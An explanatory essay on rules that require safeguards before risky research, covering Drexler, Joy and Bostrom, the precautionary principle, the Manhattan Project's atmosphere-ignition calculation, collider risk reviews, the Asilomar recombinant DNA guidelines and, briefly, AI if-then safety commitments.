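# Safety before capability: requiring safeguards before research that could threaten humanity, and how the rule has been applied to AI

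## What the principle says and why it exists

Some research could cause harm that nobody could undo. Under a safety-before-capability rule, such research may not pass a given point until stated safeguards are in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of the harm, such as a sealed laboratory, monitoring, limits on access or security against theft. Biologists adopted a rule of this kind in 1975, when they matched the containment of gene-splicing experiments to the estimated risk, and AI companies have since written their own. "Safety before capability" is a label for these rules, not the name of a codified doctrine, and the rules vary widely in strictness.

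### The four parts of a rule

Any of these rules can be described in four parts: a trigger, a safeguard, a judge and a consequence. The trigger is whatever brings the rule into force, such as a type of experiment or a test result. If the trigger is a level of danger or ability, that level is called the threshold. The safeguard is the protection that must be ready. The judge decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the safeguard is good enough, and may be the researchers themselves, their employer or a government. The consequence is what happens if the safeguard is missing. It is often a moratorium, or pause, which is a temporary halt that ends on a date, by a decision or when a safety condition is met.

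In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler (1986) proposed an early version of the rule for assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. People would experiment with them only inside tiny sealed laboratories that would burn their own contents if anyone broke in. The trigger is the wish to take a design outside. The safeguards are a safety review and "limited" assemblers, which can make only what someone has programmed them to make. A design that fails the review stays in the laboratory.

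Drexler spent pages on the laboratory's walls but only a few words on the review, which was to be "public". A later chapter partly addresses how safety would be judged. It proposes a "fact forum", a procedure modelled on courts and scientific journals, in which each side lists its key facts and cross-examines the other, and a referee looks for what they can agree on. The forum would settle questions such as how safe a given replicator is, but whether to go ahead would remain a political decision.

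### Why trial and error fails

Societies have learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. For years people disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites such delays as a main reason people began to call for precaution. Still, the lesson was useful because there were people left to apply it.

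In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Chernobyl, the world wars and the great epidemics don't meet this definition because humanity recovered from them. These disasters shaped people's instincts and institutions, but humanity can't learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, because it would get no second attempt. Protection therefore has to rest on foresight, and somebody has to pay for it before anyone has seen the harm.

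Protection against extinction benefits everyone whether they pay or not, so Bostrom expects markets to supply too little of it. Insurance often pushes firms towards safer practice, but it does not help here because no insurer could pay out after human extinction, as Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*.

The argument shows that nobody can count on surviving the first accident, not that the first accident will be fatal. People sometimes learn of a danger without suffering a catastrophe. In one of Bostrom's examples, Australian researchers were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. No person was harmed, and biologists learned that a similar change might make human smallpox deadlier. But the researchers soon published the work in the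 open literature, where others could potentially use it as instructions for making a deadlier virus.

### A small calculation

Suppose a laboratory can run a project now or wait a year for a safeguard. Waiting costs 10 units of benefit, for certain. Going ahead at once adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unrecoverable loss worth 100,000 units. The expected loss from haste is the chance times the size, 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 units, so waiting is the better choice by a wide margin even though haste would turn out fine 999 times in 1,000. In general, waiting pays when

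cost of delay < (risk that waiting removes) × (size of the loss).

With these figures the break-even point is a risk of 1 in 10,000. Below that, the laboratory should go ahead.

If the worst outcome were a recoverable accident with a loss of 5,000 units, the expected loss from haste would be 5 units, and it would make sense to proceed and learn from what went wrong. The risk also grows with the number of laboratories. If a hundred of them each independently take the 1-in-1,000 chance, the chance that at least one causes the disaster is about 9.5%, and that disaster would wipe out the other laboratories' gains too.

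The formula's weak point is its inputs. It should count only the risk that waiting removes, which may be far smaller than the total. If the safeguard works badly, or a rival runs the same project in the meantime, so that only a twentieth of the risk goes away, the year's delay saves 5 units and loses 10. The size of the loss is also disputed. Bostrom notes that counting future generations multiplies it by a factor that depends on how heavily one discounts the future. If that factor is high enough, almost any delay passes the test, which is a reason to be careful with the formula when the probability is little more than a guess.

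### How early the rule applies

The mildest version lets people make the dangerous thing but requires safeguards before anyone uses or releases it. In Drexler's sealed laboratories, for example, an engineer may build "even voracious replicators". A stricter version requires the safeguards before anyone creates the thing, because once it exists it can escape or reach people who would misuse it. The strictest version covers the research itself, on the ground that knowledge alone can be enough to do the damage. Its supporters have in mind cases like the mousepox paper.

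The earlier the rule applies, the harder it is to judge whether the work is safe. Before release, the judge can test a finished object. Before creation, the judge can only predict what it will do, and before the research begins, the judge has to guess where it will lead. Applying the rule earlier also holds back more work that would have been harmless or useful.

A rule that applies early is harder to judge well, but it may be easier to enforce, at least on people who work in public. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg looked at attempts to ban or control technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and found that bans work better on research and commercial development than on the technologies themselves. Researchers mostly work in the open, inside organisations that want to obey the law, and they need funding and a good reputation, whereas people who already break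 the law have less to lose.

### Drexler, Joy and Bostrom

Drexler started from the premise that nobody may let "a single replicating assembler of the wrong kind" loose on an unprepared world. But Drexler argued that people could not build the defences first, because building them would require assemblers. These defences, which Drexler called active shields, would work somewhat like an immune system. A dangerous replicator would also be much simpler to design than a system able to stop it, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Some period of danger was therefore unavoidable, but containment could come first, to give people time to build the shields.

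Drexler thought that trying to stop the research would fail. He argued that a democracy that suppressed it would let another power take the lead. A worldwide ban would need an agreed stopping point, and none existed, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and computing to AI, in small, profitable steps. He did want "selective, intelligently targeted delay" until people were ready.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected the shields in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired (2000). He argued that a shield strong enough to work might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This is the strictest form of the rule, because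 no safeguard would allow the research to resume. Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. It is a real precedent but an easier case, because governments developed those weapons mainly for military use, whereas the technologies that worried Joy had large commercial markets. Joy conceded that this would make a ban hard to verify. Six months later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer.

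Bostrom took a position between the two. He argued that some people will evade any ban, and that a single evasion could be fatal if the technology copies itself, but that people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. His proposal, differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means speeding up work on vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological warfare agents. The proposal is looser than a safety-before-capability rule because it gives a direction for effort without specifying what would trigger a restriction or who would decide. People can also accept it and still disagree entirely about what should come first. The same 2002 paper favoured the early development of superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond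 the human, because it could help with other dangers, including nanotechnology.

Sandberg's survey suggests when it is feasible to hold a technology back, though none of the bans worked perfectly. Bans can work when the equipment is large, costly and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single person or body makes the decision. They tend to fail when the work is cheap and hard to monitor, the incentives are strong and many parties are involved.

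### The precautionary principle and its critics

A similar idea developed separately in environmental law, starting with German policy in the 1970s. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 says that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The Rio Declaration of 1992 is milder. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists went further in the Wingspread statement, which covers any threat to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Wingspread and the Charter come closest to safety before capability, since Rio does not require an activity to wait.

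In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. Every option carries risk, so a rule against creating risk forbids the activity, regulating it, and doing nothing. Research on viruses, for example, might cause an accidental outbreak, but forgoing it might leave people without a vaccine against the natural disease. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give an answer only because people consider only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature too much, and focus on hazards that come easily to mind.

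Suppose the delayed project in the earlier calculation would also have protected against another catastrophe, so that waiting adds a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing the same 100,000 units. The expected loss from waiting is now 10 + 50 = 60 units, against 100 for haste, so waiting is still better. If the added chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from waiting rises to 110 units and haste is better. The choice therefore depends on an estimate of that chance, which the advice to "be careful" does not provide.

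The usual reply, which Sunstein helped to work out, is to narrow the principle to the worst kinds of harm. For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends buying an "option", which means giving something up now to be able to prevent the harm later. A pause in research can be such an option. For possible catastrophes, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends special precautions against the worst case, partly because politicians put off measures that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later.

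The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set tighter limits, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains through a decision rule called maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is too timid. Offered one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid getting 5 instead of 6. Gardiner would use it only when

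- nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum;
- the rejected options could end in something unacceptable;
- the threats are realistic.

These conditions exclude most of Sunstein's examples, but the objection remains when either choice could lead to catastrophe. The cautious option has to guarantee a minimum that people can live with. Delaying a single laboratory experiment often meets this condition, since the world can usually do without the result for another year. In his case for early superintelligence, Bostrom argues that delaying AI doesn't meet it, because waiting leaves humanity exposed to other existential risks. Much therefore depends on the factual question of how dangerous it is to wait.

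### Terms for the AI cases

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers first train it to predict text (pretraining) and later reward it for good results on tasks (reinforcement learning). The model can gain dangerous abilities at either stage, so a rule may apply before training, partway through it or only before release.

The trigger for requiring safeguards is often the result of a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. Because the test needs a model to run on, a rule that depends on it comes too late to govern the creation of that model, unless the developers test earlier versions during training or forecast the result.

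Anthropic and OpenAI have built safety policies around if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a system can do X, then we will have safeguard Y in place, or stop". This form doesn't specify who judges whether the commitment has been met. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It at least gives a judge something to examine, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the Wingspread group wanted for any hazardous activity.

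## The Manhattan Project's calculation on igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but its heat might also make light nuclei fuse, as they do in stars. Air is mostly nitrogen, and fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy that could heat the nitrogen around them and make more of it fuse, until the reaction had spread around the Earth. Nobody could test this by trial and error, so the physicists had to calculate the answer.

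J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group and later the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to see Arthur Compton, a superior in the bomb programme, at a holiday house in Michigan. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024) in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure the air would not ignite. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had meanwhile looked at the problem. In a 1991 interview that Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later asked the physicist Emil Konopinski to study the problem more fully, while work on the bomb continued.

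### Comparing the gains with the losses

The detailed calculation is in LA-602, a classified report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test, and the earlier reasoning was probably similar to the report's, but LA-602 does not prove what anyone had written down by July 1945.

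The method is to heat a volume of air, in theory, to some temperature and compare two rates:

safety factor = energy lost as radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion.

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out, but below 1 the air gets hotter and the reaction can spread.

To calculate the energy gain, the authors needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse. Nobody had measured this, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". In one version of the calculation, they counted every direct hit as a reaction, which gave each pair of nuclei a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In reality, most collisions end without fusion because the positively charged nuclei repel each other. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and a helium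 nucleus, although other outcomes release less. On these assumptions, each nitrogen nucleus gains about 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature in MeV. At T = 10, the gain is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

The air loses energy mainly through its electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to them, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. At lower temperatures the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains. The safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, shrinks as the air gets hotter. It reaches its minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, where radiation removes roughly 2.1 MeV for every 1.3 MeV that fusion supplies. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called this narrowing the only "disquieting" feature of the result.

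No bomb could have heated the air to 10 MeV, the temperature at which the margin is a thin 1.6. That is more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946), in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the air around a bomb at about one million. The bomb would also have to heat a large volume at once, because the helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, and in a smaller fireball they would carry their energy out into cold air. A sphere of that radius holds about 4 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei. At 10 MeV, each has an average energy of about 15 MeV, for a total of 6 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of bomb material that fissions completely releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so more than a million kilograms would have to fission, even if all of the energy heated the air. LA-602 allowed for at most 1% of the energy doing so, which raises the requirement above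 100 million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned at Trinity.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" gives a further argument against ignition by still larger bombs. In a big enough fireball, the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on the way out and carry off even more energy. The paper concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but calls for more work because of the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

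Bethe's article had already given the public a different argument. The elements in air and water are also common in stars, where they take millions or billions of years to burn even at central temperatures of about 20 million degrees. Bethe granted that this was only supporting evidence, since the temperatures inside stars were theoretical. He was confident that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but wrote that a fresh and detailed calculation would be "absolutely essential" before each test of an improved bomb. This was in effect a safety-before-capability rule, though it didn't specify who should check the calculation.

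According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse, and for security reasons the young scientists who used it did not learn what the data was for. Their measurements showed that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1975 Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, reported a computer calculation to the government in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. The calculation assumed a 375-megaton explosion, about seven times as powerful as the largest bomb ever detonated, and gave each nitrogen nucleus a target area five times its geometric size. The reaction still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the initial energy.

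### Did Compton set a limit?

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in The American Weekly. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage in which Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". The calculation gave a slightly lower figure, and the project continued.

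If the story is true, Compton set a numerical threshold for an existential risk and had the authority to apply it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, so on this account even the fear of a German bomb did not justify accepting a higher risk.

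There are good reasons to doubt the figure. LA-602 gives a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability of disaster. Converting one to the other would have required an estimate of how likely the physics was to be wrong. When the figure resurfaced in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. The science writer Philip Ball points out in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) that many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat passages of his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

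But Bethe's word "impossible" also dates from later. Soon after the war, Time reported, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely". In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, which gave him a reason to emphasize the earlier uncertainty. In an oral history for Web of Stories, he said later measurements and calculations had raised the assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". The remark is loose and was made decades afterwards, but it suggests that at least one author did think in terms of a small remaining chance.

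It is likely that the physicists convinced themselves by calculation that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and that nobody formally applied a risk limit of three in a million. Before the Trinity test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. The flash lasted so long that James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, at first thought it had.

### A calculation that failed

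On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, according to a caption the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists added to its reprint of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). Press reports from 1954, repeated in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, put the expected yield at 4 to 6 megatons and the actual yield at about 14. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

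The usual explanation, also given in the Physics Forums thread *How much risk with first nuclear explosion test?*, is that the designers left out a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. They knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but treated the more common lithium-7 as inert. The explosion's fast neutrons made lithium-7 produce tritium too. The designers were among the world's best-funded weapons scientists, and their own observers were stationed close enough to be in danger.

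A 2.5-fold error of this kind in LA-602, in the wrong direction, would have cut the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 0.6, but it would not have made up a 100-million-fold shortage of energy. Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict a yield, so an omission could throw them off in either direction, whereas LA-602 sought an upper limit and made the more dangerous assumption wherever there was doubt. That approach protects against wrong values for the reactions it considered, but not against a reaction that nobody had listed.

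Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 left out how the bomb's neutrons would turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Nuclear tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. The omission had no bearing on ignition, and the original conclusion stands. In *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (Advanced Science News, 2024), Wiescher said that people in the early test programme "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", though in hindsight the models were pretty good.

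### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at very high energy. Members of the public worried that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that possibility but mentioned another, strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter made partly of strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei do not contain. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow, and might eventually convert the whole Earth into strange matter. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson as saying that, for this to happen, strangelets would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps, carry negative charge when theory strongly favours positive,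 and be something that RHIC could make.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza and colleagues (1999) found the disaster mechanisms "firmly excluded" and saw no reason to delay. Their case was partly theoretical and partly similar to Bethe's argument from the stars. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. From the Moon's survival, they calculated an upper limit on the chance that RHIC would cause a disaster in its planned ten years of operation, or about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions. Arnon Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, made a similar calculation and also concluded that RHIC was safe. Their conclusion is more credible because CERN had something to gain from a delay at a rival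 laboratory, although CERN was also planning its own heavy-ion collisions.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found problems in the limits drawn from cosmic rays, though he thought these problems did not affect the theoretical case against strangelets. The limits depend on assumptions about how strangelets form, how fast they move and how stable they are. A strangelet made on the Moon by a cosmic ray would move fast and might break up before it could do harm, whereas one made in a collider, where two beams meet head-on, could be almost at rest. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) noted that the Brookhaven reviewers had revised their paper to concede that strangelets with sufficiently unfortunate properties would invalidate all such limits. They also no longer tried to decide what risk was acceptable. RHIC had begun operating that summer.

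Kent also objected to the word "safe". Dar and colleagues had written that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent observed that a limit 10⁸ times weaker would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years. Five years times 10⁸ is 500 million years, so the original limit allowed a high probability of disaster over the same period that Dar and colleagues called safe. Spread evenly, that is about one chance in 50 million over ten years of operation, or about 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. This was only an upper limit, and the true risk could have been far smaller. But a reactor or a new drug with the same expected toll would have needed a regulator's review, whereas the laboratory had commissioned its own review of RHIC and nobody had set an acceptable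 level of risk beforehand.

CERN published safety reviews of its larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 2003 and 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk in Oxford. Both colliders have run for years without harm.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

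A figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ is hard to take at face value, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is so much larger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out the problem in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that disaster has a one in a thousand chance if the argument is flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about one in a billion, to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly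 all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. It stays at about one in a million if P(X|A) is lowered to Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰, or to zero to match Bethe's claim that ignition is impossible.

One in a thousand may be too low a failure rate for expert arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal came under the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They also divide an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, any of which can fail. Castle Bravo looks like a failure of the model, since the general theory of nuclear reactions was sound but the list of reactions was incomplete. If each part has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.999³, or about 0.997, and the risk in the example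 rises to three in a million. That is the limit in Buck's article, so a single paper calculation of that quality would only just have met it, however large a margin the calculation showed.

The weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to measure. Most errors in LA-602 would have left the huge shortage of energy in place, so a flaw would not by itself have meant that the atmosphere would ignite. Someone who puts that chance at one in a billion will again get a total of about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues rightly say that even crude values are enough to change how people read a very small reported risk, but the result is only as good as the guess. They also consider the objection that an unknown error could just as well make the danger smaller. A reported risk close to zero has almost no room to fall, so allowing for error pushes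 the estimate up.

A second, independent argument can reduce the chance of a flaw but not eliminate it. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. The physicists who studied the atmosphere had several arguments, including the radiation losses, the shortage of energy and the survival of nitrogen in stars, but these were not fully independent because they relied on much of the same nuclear theory. The accelerator measurements at Oak Ridge tested that theory directly, but they came several years after Trinity.

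## The Asilomar conference and the rules for recombinant DNA

Unlike the physicists who worried about the atmosphere, the biologists who began to splice genes in the early 1970s had no theory that let them put an upper limit on the danger. They put off some experiments, met to discuss the hazards, and agreed on stricter precautions for experiments with a higher estimated risk.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

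Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some newborn laboratory animals, to DNA from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The laboratory then planned to put the product into living *E. coli*, which would copy it whenever they divided. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that after Janet Mertz, one of Berg's students, explained the plan at a course, Robert Pollack, a teacher there, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and these bacteria would carry genes known to cause cancer in animals. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and dropped the plan.

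Some evidence about the virus SV40 was reassuring. The biochemist Maxine Singer (1977) noted in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that millions of people had accidentally received it in polio vaccines in the 1950s, with no sign of harm. But none of them had carried its genes in their gut bacteria.

Berg's decision to give up his experiment was enough only while few other laboratories could do such work. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference about a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Berg told Grace that such work soon became simple enough for a high-school experiment. The scientists at the conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy set up a committee under Berg. Researchers were already asking for plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria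 copy and sometimes pass to one another. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he was "really shocked".

The committee published its answer in the journal Science on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to hold off from two types of experiment:

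- making plasmids that could give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

In the letter, the committee conceded that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The pause was to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biology, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

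Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that everyone observed the moratorium, although nobody had the power to enforce it. The small size of the field helped, as did the small number of experiments the pause covered. Grace reports that the committee kept the list of experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

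### Matching containment to risk

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. On the last evening the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what damages scientists and their institutions might owe if the research hurt anyone. The talk frightened many listeners, and Grace counts it among the reasons the participants produced recommendations the next day. The organisers had drafted a statement and hoped to avoid a vote, because they expected no consensus. The participants insisted on voting, and a large majority approved the statement. Those who voted against it included James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind, and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method with Boyer.

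In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the two principles that came out of the meeting: containment should be "an essential consideration in the experimental design", and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement set four levels of containment, each adding to the precautions of the one below.

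| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are easy to assess and probably minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that probably won't cause more disease, resist treatment or behave differently in nature | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | The result could well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lowered air pressure, host organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
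| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts that can grow only in the laboratory |

The source of the DNA largely decided the level of containment. Joining DNA from two bacteria needed only minimal containment if they already swapped genes in nature, and at least low containment otherwise. DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, needed moderate containment and a weakened host because it might contain unknown viruses able to infect people. Once researchers had purified a piece of DNA and shown it was harmless, they could use low containment.

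Three kinds of experiment had to wait, because no existing host or laboratory could contain them well enough:

- cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens;
- cloning DNA that contained toxin genes;
- growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA that could make harmful products.

The statement described the first risk estimates as "difficult and intuitive", so it called for more protection at the start and for changes as knowledge improved. Until national rules existed, individual scientists had to judge their own experiments and decide whether any needed more containment than the statement suggested. Schemes of this kind shaped today's laboratory biosafety levels, on which the AI company Anthropic later modelled its own safety levels.

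### The NIH guidelines and the wait for a safer bacterium

The NIH advisory committee first met immediately after the conference, and the NIH adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, describes the drafting of the permanent rules. The committee circulated a draft in the summer of 1975, and most of the critics who wrote in called it too lax. A subcommittee rewrote it, and in December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. After a public meeting, the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. Under federal law, an environmental review would normally have come first, but Fredrickson did not wait for it because he reasoned that dangerous organisms were more likely to escape without guidelines.

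The guidelines gave most experiments one grade for physical containment and another for biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a specially isolated facility. Biological containment meant that the host bacteria, and the plasmids or viruses used to carry DNA into them, had little ability to survive outside the laboratory. The Asilomar participants had put great hope in this method, because strict physical containment could reduce the chance of an escape but not eliminate it. An escaped organism could also multiply. Cobb (2025) recalls in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the biologist Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, had warned before the meeting that accidents in this field "are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

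For *E. coli* there were three biological grades:

- EK1 was K-12, a common laboratory strain that rarely settles in a healthy gut, with plasmids or viruses unlikely to spread.
- EK2 was a weakened version. Laboratory tests had to show that a gene on the plasmid or virus would survive outside special laboratory conditions no more than once in 100 million times.
- EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

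The required combination depended on the experiment. In a "shotgun" experiment, researchers cut up all of an organism's DNA and cloned the mixture without knowing which genes were in it. Shotgun experiments with DNA from most plants required P2 and EK1. Those with DNA from birds or from mammals other than primates required P3 and EK2, and those with primate DNA required either P3 and EK3 or P4 and EK2. Researchers who started with a harmless fragment, purified to 99%, could drop one step on either scale.

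Some of this work was permitted but could not begin until the NIH director had certified the EK2 or EK3 system it would use. By January 1977, Singer reported, the NIH had certified only one weakened strain, χ1776, for use with either of two plasmids, and one weakened virus. Before the first certification, NIH-funded researchers could not do shotgun experiments with mouse or chicken DNA in *E. coli*. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system, so shotgun experiments with primate DNA were possible only in the few P4 laboratories.

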